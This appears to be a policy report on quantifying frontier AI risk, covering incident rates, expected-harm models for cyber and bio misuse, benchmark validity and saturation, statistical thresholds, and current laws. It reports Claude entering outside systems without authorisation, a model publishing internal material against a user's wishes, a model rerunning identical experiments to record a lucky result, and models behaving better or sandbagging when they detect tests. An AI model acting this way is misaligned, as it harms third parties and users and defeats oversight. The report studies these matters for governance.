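Anthropic did publish how many transcripts it searched for incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The scan found three cases of Claude getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Staff later discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet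 access for closer review, and found no others as serious.

The rate is one in 47,000 (from the first scan), one in 2.3 million or one in 120 million, depending on the denominator. All three calculations are correct, but about 98% of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so including them makes the rate look reassuringly low. A useful denominator includes only the occasions when an agent could have done the harm in question.

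Aviation has had a common definition for decades. Under the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules, an accident involves a death or serious injury, major damage to the aircraft, or a missing aircraft, between the first passenger boarding for a flight and the last one leaving. Statisticians divide the number of accidents by departures or flight hours. An equivalent for AI agents could be:

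Incident rate = unauthorised actions above a fixed severity ÷ hours in which agents could affect outside systems

Suppose one company records 19 such incidents in 50 million agent-hours and another records four in 2 million. The first company's rate is 0.38 per million hours and the second's is 2, so the company with fewer incidents has a rate about five times as high.

The comparison would still be less reliable than in aviation. A plane crash is hard to hide, but an unauthorised login may go unnoticed, so a fair comparison would require companies to search their logs equally well. An hour spent booking hotels is also very different from an hour spent testing network security. Even a record of no incidents in 10 million hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of 0.3 per million, or 300 incidents in a billion hours of use. Several laws now set deadlines for reporting serious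 incidents, but to calculate a rate, regulators would also need companies to report agent-hours.

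## Can test results be converted into expected harm?

A score on a practice network, the hours needed to bypass a safeguard and a count of incidents are in different units, so nobody can add them or compare them directly with a limit on harm. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* that testers of cyber skills should also study which attackers would adopt a model and how much damage they could do. Expected-harm models combine all of this into a single figure in dollars or deaths per year.

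### Using a limit on harm to set a limit on capability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes using such estimates to set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much added risk is acceptable. It would then model how an AI system could cause harm and look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the threshold, and ordinary tests show whether a new model has reached it.

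Setting a limit on expected harm has two advantages over choosing a capability threshold directly. A company can measure cyber and biological risks in the same unit, deaths or dollars, so it is less likely to be strict about one and lax about the other by accident. Developers can also look for the cheapest safeguards that bring the risk below the limit.

The main objection is that the estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. A limit on expected harm also gives a company's staff a reason to choose assumptions that keep the estimate below it. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each stage of an attack, which would make the overall estimate harder to manipulate.

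They conclude that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds and release decisions but not determine either. For example, a company whose estimate exceeds the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Companies could rely more on the estimates if estimation methods improved.

### The six steps of a risk model

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed method so far. The researchers developed its six steps by modeling the risk of cyber attacks.

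1. **Choose scenarios.** Modellers combine types of attacker, target and method. This produced 560 combinations for cyber attacks, which they cut to nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state.
2. **Divide each scenario into parts.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of getting through each stage of the attack, and the damage if it succeeds.
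3. **Estimate the baseline.** Modellers use crime statistics and case studies to estimate each part without AI, and an expert reviews the values. As a check, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. The reviewer objected to all three.
4. **Choose indicators.** For each part, they look for a benchmark that researchers trust, that resembles the real task, and that the best models have not yet mastered.
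5. **Ask experts about the effect of AI.** Experts suppose that a certain benchmark task is the hardest that a model can reliably solve, and estimate how likely criminals with full access to that model are to complete a stage of the attack. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discuss their answers and estimate again.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer draws a value for every part from one expert's ranges, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts. The result is a range of possible harms, with a probability for each.

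The underlying formula is:

Added expected harm = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × H₁) − Σ (N₀ × P₀ × H₀)

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm per success. Values marked 1 are with AI, and those marked 0 are without it. Σ means the sum over all kinds of attack.

In an invented example, criminals make 100,000 attempts a year at one kind of attack, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The baseline is therefore 2,000 successes and $1 billion of damage a year. A new model raises the success rate to 3%, which adds 1,000 successes and $500 million of damage a year. If the developer restricts access so that only a tenth of the exposure remains, the added harm falls to $50 million.

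The 2% could be the product of three probabilities: a 40% chance of getting into a network, a 20% chance of then taking control of it, and a 25% chance that the victim then pays. A model that only helped with getting in, raising that chance to 60%, would raise the total to 3%. If it also attracted enough new criminals to raise the number of attempts to 120,000, the added harm would be $800 million.

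A developer could use the same numbers to turn a limit on harm into a capability threshold. If the limit were $100 million a year, the success rate could rise only to 2.2%. The developer would ask experts which benchmark tasks a model would have to solve to raise the rate that far, and would set its threshold there.

### Where the experts disagreed

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to all nine scenarios. They approached 43 cyber security experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The scenario had ten parts and five levels of AI ability, so each expert could have to make up to 50 estimates per round, though the researchers skipped parts where success was already very likely without AI. For the other scenarios,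 they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds.

Both human and simulated experts gave estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ more than tenfold. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities, which is a serious problem because the method's result depends equally on both.

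In seven of the nine scenarios, the models of late 2025 increased expected harm. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, they appeared to reduce it. Part of this reduction was an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which left out some of the most expensive attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

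The indicators also went out of date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in the study. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled Cybench out for their own model because the best AI systems were solving about 93% of its tasks. Experts can still say what solving the hardest task would imply, but the benchmark can no longer distinguish between models that have solved it.

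### An estimate for cyber crime

Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate the harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Their baseline is the estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) that cyber crime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Individuals and businesses each lose about $200 billion of this, and extra spending on defence makes up the rest. The loss figures come from a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, scaled up to the whole world.

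The baseline matters because even a small percentage increase in a large harm can cost a lot of money. A 20% increase in cyber crime would cost $100 billion a year, and a 0.2% increase would cost $1 billion.

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of damage per success, which comes to $100 billion. They assume that AI adds 10% more attempts and that 60% of these succeed. The 60% comes from "The Last Ones", AISI's practice network, which Mythos Preview completed in full in six of ten attempts. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion. Similar calculations for the other nine kinds bring the total to $67.9 billion a year if the model is available to the public.

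To compare ways of releasing the model, they multiply the harm from each kind of attack by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access.

| Release condition | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
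| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The factors for vetted customers vary because a state's intelligence service can pose as a legitimate company more easily than a petty criminal can. To keep the total below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9). The target would be about 7.4% at the low end of the baseline interval and about 0.74% at the high end.

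### How much of the result is assumption

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose most of these values themselves. They set the parts of the baseline to add up to $500 billion, and they cite no source for the exposure factors. Whether vetting is good enough depends on those factors. If vetted access left 9%, rather than 0.9%, of the added harm from attacks on large companies, the total for vetted customers would rise from $0.32 billion to about $1.8 billion, and the model would fail the $1 billion test.

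The range results have little influence on the $67.9 billion estimate. About 73% of it comes from phishing, email fraud, common malware and ransomware against small businesses, for which the calculation doesn't use the range. The estimate would still be about $49.9 billion for a model that never completed the range. Estimated harm from public access to a much weaker model would also be nearly fifty times the limit, so the calculation is little help in deciding which models need stronger safeguards. Anterola and colleagues do not base their proposed cyber threshold, which is any full completion of the range, on the dollar figures.

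The 60% success rate is also doubtful. Multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack, using values from Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, gives 8.4%, about a seventh as much. Neither figure is a good measure of success against large companies, because the 60% comes from a range with no active defenders and the 8.4% from estimates for attacks on smaller businesses. Using 8.4% would cut the added harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

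The total is lower than it might be because the calculation covers only the additional attempts and leaves out existing criminals who start using the model. If all of them did, and their success rate against large companies also rose from 50% to 60%, the added harm from ransomware against those companies would rise from $12 billion to $32 billion. Anterola and colleagues also leave out any benefit to defenders, who can use the same model to find and fix flaws. If AI defences stopped three-quarters of the added harm from the simpler attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

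A more basic problem is that the comparison with $1 billion sets a year of mostly small crimes against a threshold for damage from a single incident. A million frauds of $1,000 each would total $1 billion, though none would count as catastrophic under California's SB 53, the law that sets the threshold. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference point.

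A model of one large event would fit the legal definition better. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* takes this approach to self-spreading malware like WannaCry, which by high estimates did about $10 billion of damage in 2017. In its analysis, the main obstacle for attackers is developing an "elite exploit", which spreads through widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. But larger events have fewer precedents. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would have to be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any grid cyber attack so far.

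### Why biology produced no number

Anterola and colleagues also applied the method to biological weapons, but stopped before calculating deaths. Successful sophisticated attacks are so rare that the researchers treat their historical rate as effectively zero, which leaves no observed number of attempts, success rate or number of deaths per attack from which to build a baseline.

The absence of attacks puts only a loose upper limit on the baseline. Thirty years without an attack would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one every ten years. If an attack could kill a million people, the expected harm could be anywhere from almost nothing to 100,000 deaths a year.

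The available tests also focus on the wrong stages of an attack. Anterola and colleagues identify six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Most tests cover planning and laboratory knowledge, but the hardest stages depend more on materials and practical skill. Suppose attackers succeed at planning 80% of the time and at a later, practical stage 1% of the time. A model that raised the first figure to 100% would increase the overall chance of success by only a quarter, while one that raised the second to 2% would double it. No existing biological test covers all six stages, still distinguishes between the best models and has been accepted across companies.

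Even the structure of the calculation is uncertain. Multiplying the probabilities of the six stages would underestimate the risk if attackers can get through some stages in more than one way, as they can when breaking into a network. Specialists disagree about how many stages this applies to.

Experts could still supply estimates. Murray and colleagues cite work by Luca Righetti that starts from a hypothetical trial in which AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti then estimates how much this would increase the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. This is a reasonable way to explore what a trial result would mean, but the estimates would be nearly impossible to check, whereas researchers can compare at least some of their assumptions about cyber crime with records of real attacks.

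### What aviation and nuclear power have that AI lacks

The US aviation limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight-hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. No manufacturer can test this directly, since showing it with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight-hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of components. If an aircraft has three independent systems that each fail in one hour out of 1,000, and any one can keep it flying, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. Decades of maintenance and accident records help engineers check both the failure rates and the assumption that the systems fail independently.

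AI developers can't multiply the failure rates of their safeguards to get an overall failure rate. An attacker who finds a wording that defeats one filter may well defeat others, so three filters that each stop 99.9% of harmful requests could together let through far more than one in a billion. New models also arrive every few months, so even good incident data soon describes a product that few people use.

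Failure data can show whether an industry meets its target, but not what the target should be. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Many regulators seem to have copied their limits from others. The maritime industry borrowed its ratio of benefit to risk from aviation and measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI if much of its value came from scientific discoveries.

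The older industries still offer some lessons. US nuclear regulators use safety goals to decide what requirements all plants should meet, much as Koessler and colleagues would use risk limits to set capability thresholds. Nuclear engineers also rely on structured expert judgement where they lack data. US space regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, but replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A regulator that applied a separate $1 billion limit to each of nine cyber scenarios would likewise accept up to $9 billion of harm in total.

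### Rough numbers and false precision

Murray and colleagues defend numerical estimates partly because they can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase cyber crime tenfold and no increase follows, the modelers have to revise it, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is much harder to refute.

This argument works for a tenfold increase, but not for the smaller increases in current estimates. Anterola and colleagues estimate an increase of $67.9 billion, which is about 14% of a baseline that could be wrong by a factor of five. Lukosiute and colleagues consider data on cyber crime too incomplete to show a gradual increase caused by AI, so crime statistics could hardly confirm or refute the figure. Murray and colleagues also propose publishing predictions of uplift trial results before the trials take place. That would be a better test, but only of the part of the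 estimate that concerns attackers' abilities.

A stronger argument for numbers is that they let readers see the assumptions behind an estimate. Anterola and colleagues published every value they used, so a reader can see that the range results hardly affect the total and that two ways of estimating the same success rate differ sevenfold. Nobody could have found these weaknesses if they had written only that Mythos Preview posed a "severe" risk.

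People may quote the total without the assumptions behind it. Ziosi and colleagues warn against settling too early on simplified risk scores, especially where one risk covers many interacting scenarios. Anterola and colleagues give single values and leave out the last step of Murray and colleagues' method, which would have produced a range. Even a range can be too narrow, and Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate harm when a few rare attacks cause most of the damage. They also point out that if testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, every estimate based on those tests will be too low.

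Coarser estimates avoid some of the false precision. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes semi-quantitative methods, which attach numbers to broad categories. Murray and colleagues discuss one scheme whose bands each span orders of magnitude. Bands would suit the cyber estimate, because the evidence on public access supports nothing more precise than "tens of billions a year", and perhaps not even that. They would not settle a close case, such as whether vetted access stays below $1 billion.

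Expected-harm models are more useful for comparing two ways of releasing the same model. If cyber crime costs $250 billion rather than $500 billion, the estimates of harm for public and vetted access both halve, and their ratio stays the same. That ratio depends mainly on the exposure factors. Auditors could partly measure these by checking how often false identities pass vetting, how often banned requests get past the filters and how many customer accounts criminals take over. Such measurements would improve a release decision more than refining the estimate of cyber crime's global cost.

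## What goes wrong when a test score becomes a legal threshold?

Because estimates of expected harm are so uncertain, a law is more likely to base its duties directly on a test score. A researcher can publish a score with caveats and correct it later, but under a legal threshold the score is either a pass or a fail, and a company that fails may have to withhold a product. Weaknesses in the test that researchers can tolerate then become loopholes or grounds for a lawsuit.

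### Benchmarks that miss their target

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the thing it is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for this quality in 445 benchmarks for language models. The Oxford-led team searched the proceedings of six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and 29 experts assessed the papers with a common questionnaire. They found that:

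- 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is an example.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 27% used questions chosen because they were easy to obtain.
- 53% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark was valid.
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

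On a test of 100 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way from chance alone, so a legal threshold of 60% would often put equally good models on opposite sides.

The review covers academic benchmarks, but the private tests that developers ran in 2026 have similar problems. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48% on the hardest version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic's threshold for concern was 22%, the average expert score. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of earlier high-scoring models suggests that passing this threshold is weak evidence that a model would help someone make a weapon.

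In their checklist, Bean and colleagues recommend that test designers define the ability precisely, list what the test leaves out, draw questions from a defined range of tasks, and check whether something irrelevant, such as a strict answer format, affects the score. Designers can also check that scores agree with those from different tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and do not simply follow scores for unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies these two ideas to 56 benchmarks. If a test of weapons knowledge ranked models in the same order as a mathematics exam, it would probably be measuring general ability. A legislature could require this kind of evidence before a score has any legal effect.

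### The same model on different budgets

A score also depends on the testers' effort, including how many tokens they let the model use. AISI measured the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time. One recent model managed tasks of about 40 minutes when allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, and about four hours when allowed 50 million. A rule with a two-hour threshold would apply to this model only if it were tested with the larger token budget.

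AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A small token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are usually the ones a regulator cares about. Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones do. Over the past year, AISI's trend in cyber ability was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a budget that was adequate for last year's models may understate what this year's can do.

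The software around the model matters too. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a piece of machine-learning code. The best result was 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard set-up and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold improvement would take an expert about 40 hours, and the model reached that level only with the experimental software. (It passed Anthropic's formal threshold, 100-fold, either way.)

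Trials with people have the same weakness. Experts who used Opus 4.6 to plan the reconstruction of a virus made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 5.6 for those who used Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.6 users had three days and the others had four, so the result doesn't show that the newer model was less helpful.

AISI's remedy is to publish a curve of results at different computing budgets. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that more computation no longer lets the model solve harder tasks. This should work for some tests, such as a set of medical questions on which every model stopped improving within the usual budget. But *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no such plateau on AISI's two practice networks, where performance kept rising with the logarithm of the computation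 used.

Without a plateau, a regulator has to choose a budget by deciding which attackers to worry about. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* treats results at low budgets as informative about people with few resources, and results at high budgets as informative about well-funded groups. The rule would also have to specify the tools, the number of answers a model may submit, and whether it is told when an answer is wrong. A hacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked, so a test without feedback could make a model look safer than it is.

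### Tests that run out of room

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, went from useful to saturated in about five months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved 60% of the challenges that Anthropic used. Opus 4.5 solved 79% in November, and Opus 4.6 solved 93% in February 2026. In April, Anthropic reported 100% for Mythos Preview and judged the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative".

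Anthropic also found that it had marked some correct answers as wrong. After the corrections, Opus 4.5 scored 89% on a slightly smaller set of challenges. If the legal threshold had been 85%, the model would have counted as permitted for months because of a marking error.

Models can saturate a replacement test before anyone adopts it. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues suggested CyberGym as a possible indicator. It tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software. They considered it unsaturated because the best success rate they had found was about 20%, but Anthropic had already reported 83% for Mythos Preview in April. AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks is also nearly saturated. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost always completed even the longest tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours, so the tasks could not measure the limits of the two models'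 ability.

If every leading model exceeds a test's threshold, the test can still clear weak models, but it no longer distinguishes among the leading ones, and decisions about them have to rest on other evidence. This happened with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Opus 4.6 saturated most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the last five. All of them had either misunderstood the threshold or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection, and the final count was zero out of 16.

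The five may well have been mistaken, but Anthropic doesn't report questioning the other 11, so the follow-up could only lower the count. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of a system card from July 2026, Mowshowitz complained that the autonomy tests were still "fully saturated" and said he saw no sign of a fix.

The best remedy is to build harder tests before the current ones become too easy. Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in its capability index were already too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's overall score less certain. Although it would be expensive, a regulator could plan to retire a test when the leading models reach, say, 80%, and run the old and new versions side by side for a few months to see how the scores correspond.

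### When a model recognises a test

Models increasingly detect artificial situations, and some behave better when they do. In AISI's follow-up to the July 2026 incident, newer Claude models often suspected they were being tested, which casts some doubt on their good results. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, although this is harder to hide if it does well on closely related harmless tasks.

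More realistic tests help, but they are difficult to build. Anthropic began using early versions of Mythos Preview internally without knowing how risky they were. On tests of the model's decisions, all these versions looked safer than Opus 4.6. In daily use, they caused a few dozen significant incidents, including one in which the model published internal technical material against the user's wishes. Anthropic partly blames its automated tests, which do not imitate long sessions on networked computers well.

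Records of real use are therefore an important check on test results. A regulator could also give bad test results more weight than good ones. Serious misbehaviour in a test is good evidence of a problem, whether or not the model detected that it was being tested, but good behaviour is weaker evidence and shouldn't be enough on its own to lift a restriction.

### Pressure on the score

When a measure becomes a target, people find ways to meet it without achieving what it was meant to measure. AI companies usually want high scores, which attract customers, but a legal threshold on dangerous abilities would give them a reason to want low ones. They could give the model poor tools during the test, or train it to fail on questions like those on the test while leaving most of the ability intact.

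Developers could also repeat the test. Suppose a model completes an attack in 5% of attempts and the law requires ten attempts without a success. The model has a 60% chance of passing. If the developer can run the whole test three times and submit the best result, the chance rises to 94%. Anthropic describes a session in which Mythos Preview did something similar. The model was supposed to make a program faster, but it ran about 160 extra experiments, many of them with identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded one as a new best.

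Some distortion is accidental. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reused earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that a model saw the questions during training. That would raise its score and could cause a false alarm. A developer that sets its own threshold can also change it. In the virus-planning trial, Anthropic first treated an error rate below 25% as an important warning sign, then lowered the figure to 10% after consulting experts. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users had an error rate of 37%, but a later model with a rate of 15% would trigger the warning only under the old threshold.

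An outside tester can prevent much of this by keeping the tasks secret, running the tests itself, and counting every run. If a model's failure rate on the secret tasks differs from its rate on public tasks of similar difficulty, the developer may have trained it on the public ones. The tester would also need to replace tasks regularly, since each use gives someone a chance to learn their contents.

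### Models that improve after the test

Developers often test one version of a model and release another. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, completions of "The Last Ones" rose from three to six, so a certificate based on the first version would have been out of date almost immediately. Users can also add better software and larger budgets when the model doesn't change, as the experimental set-up for Opus 4.6 showed.

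A law can deal with new versions by requiring another test after further training, a major new tool or a wider release. It can allow for the other problems by setting the threshold below the level considered dangerous. In AISI's example, a larger budget increased the length of task the model could complete about sixfold. If regulators considered a model dangerous once it could complete eight-hour tasks, but could only test it with the smaller budget, they might set the threshold at 80 minutes. The right margin would differ between models, and a large one would include some harmless models, so reaching the threshold should probably lead to more testing rather than a ban.

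### How the number of attempts sets the threshold

Even a valid, unsaturated test with a fixed budget can have a statistical problem. Anterola and colleagues want stronger safeguards for any model that can complete "The Last Ones". Under their formal rule, testers fix the number of attempts in advance, count the completions and calculate an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval for the model's true completion rate. The model needs the stronger safeguards if the lower end of the interval is above zero. They chose this wording so that the result would not depend on "a single noisy draw".

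In fact, it depends on exactly that. With a 95% interval, the lower end, L, is the completion rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one would occur only 2.5% of the time. For one completion in n attempts:

1 − (1 − L)^n = 0.025, so L = 1 − 0.975^(1/n)

With one success, the lower bound of the confidence interval is 0.25% for ten attempts and 0.05% for 50. It shrinks as the number of attempts grows, but it is zero only when there are no successes. A rule that requires the lower bound to be above zero therefore requires only one success, and the confidence interval adds nothing.

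If a model's true completion rate is p and its n attempts are independent, the chance that it triggers the rule is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| True completion rate | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Anterola and colleagues preferred a yes-or-no rule, triggered by a single success, to a 5% threshold because somebody would have to justify the 5%. But the number of attempts creates a similar, implicit threshold. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will probably pass a ten-attempt test and very likely fail a 50-attempt one. A model has an even chance of triggering the rule at a completion rate of 6.7% with ten attempts, and at 1.4% with 50. Fixing the number of attempts in advance stops testers from continuing until they get the answer they want, but the proposal doesn't say what the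 number should be.

Setting an explicit threshold of 5% would also require deciding who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator had to show that the true rate is above 5%, using the same kind of interval, it would need at least three completions in ten attempts. AISI's first count of two for GPT-5.5 would not have been enough, but its later count of three would have been. If the developer had to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, it would need 59 attempts without a single completion, or up to 5.9 billion tokens at 100 million per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6's record of no completions in ten attempts would not be enough, since it is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%.

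More attempts reduce the effect of luck, but they all attack the same practice network, so they can't show whether the model would do as well on a different one.

### What a missed danger costs

Suppose that testers have solved all of these problems and can state the probability that a model is dangerous. (This is a different quantity from the completion rate.) They still need to know how high the probability must be before someone acts. On a simple view, a restriction is justified if:

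probability of danger × cost of missing it > probability of no danger × cost of a false alarm

If missing a real danger is R times as bad as a false alarm, a regulator should act when the probability of danger exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + R).

| Cost of a missed danger, relative to a false alarm | Act when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 19 times | 5% |
| 99 times | 1% |

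The same test result can justify different decisions, depending on how much worse a missed danger is considered than a false alarm. In an invented example, experts think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous before it is tested. The test flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. If it flags this model, the probability of danger rises to 33%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 1.4%. Someone who considers a missed danger 19 times as bad as a false alarm would restrict the model only if the test flagged it. Someone who considers it 99 times as bad would restrict the model even if the test didn't flag it, and someone who considers the two errors equally bad would release it even if the test did.

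Anthropic asked its staff whether the model could replace a junior researcher "with over 50% probability", so an employee who put the chance at 30% should have answered no. Perhaps unintentionally, the 50% cutoff treats a false alarm as being as bad as a missed danger. If a missed danger is 19 times as bad, the cutoff should be 5%, and a 30% chance is six times that.

Experts can help estimate the consequences of each mistake. A missed danger might kill people, while a false alarm might delay a model that hospitals and network defenders would use. But experts can't determine from test data how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a given chance of mass death, or how to weigh harm to one group against benefits to another, because those are value judgements. The relative harm of the two mistakes also depends on what the threshold triggers. A false alarm that leads to two more weeks of testing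 does much less harm than one that keeps a product off the market, so a law could reasonably require tests at a 5% probability of danger and a restriction only at 20%.

### Fixed numbers, updatable numbers and descriptions

Lawmakers can put a number in the statute, let an agency set and revise it, or describe the dangerous ability in words.

| | Predictability | Gaming | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
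| Fixed number in a statute | High, as long as the test procedure is fixed too | Easiest, because the target stays still | Slowest, because the legislature has to amend the law |
| Number an agency can update | Moderate, if the agency publishes its criteria and gives notice of changes | Harder, because the agency can replace worn-out tests, though companies can lobby it | Faster, depending on how much consultation the law requires |
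| Descriptive standard | Low until a regulator or court has interpreted it | Hard to train for, but easy to argue about | Needs no amendment, but each disputed case takes time |

A fixed legal threshold suits a quantity that can be measured the same way every year. Even training compute, which is easy to count, has become a much weaker indicator of capability as algorithms have improved. Thresholds based on test scores go out of date even faster. If legislators had set a threshold of 90% on Cybench in November 2025, when Opus 4.5's published score was 79%, it would have seemed demanding. Opus 4.6 would have crossed it within three months, and by April 2026 the test could no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one.

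A threshold described in words lasts longer than one set by a test score. OpenAI's phrase "reasonably hardened targets" will still make sense when every current benchmark is obsolete. But a company and a regulator could disagree about whether a network is reasonably hardened, and the company has more information and a strong interest in the answer. A vague standard may also burden cautious developers more than others, because cautious developers will hold back in doubtful cases.

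Thresholds that an agency can update are probably the best choice for capability tests, provided that the statute limits the agency's discretion. The statute could describe the ability that worries legislators and state who has the burden of proof and how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. The agency would choose the test, the token budget, the number of attempts and the threshold score, and publish its reasons for each. Each number could expire after six or 12 months unless the agency renewed it. To keep the rule predictable, a new number could apply only to models whose final tests begin at least 60 days after its publication, with an exception for emergencies.

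## Who sets the thresholds under current laws?

In the four main laws on frontier models, legislators in the EU, California, New York and Illinois have specified how much training compute brings a model under the law. The three states have also defined catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. None of the four laws sets a threshold for dangerous abilities, so developers decide for themselves how capable a model has to be before it needs stronger safeguards.

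| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP, which a developer can contest | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Who can change it | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state office | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |
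| Who chooses the measure of danger | Developer, within a code of practice | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who sets the acceptable level | Developer, but the Commission can intervene | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who runs the tests | Developer and outside evaluators; the Commission can run its own | Developer, which describes its use of third parties | As in California | As in California; an auditor also checks compliance |
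| Who enforces | Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General | Attorney General; a state office makes rules | Attorney General; a state agency receives reports |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

### The EU's presumption

The EU AI Act places heavier duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, these are models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and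 the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25 FLOP. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it has to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- the training compute, or a proxy such as cost or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
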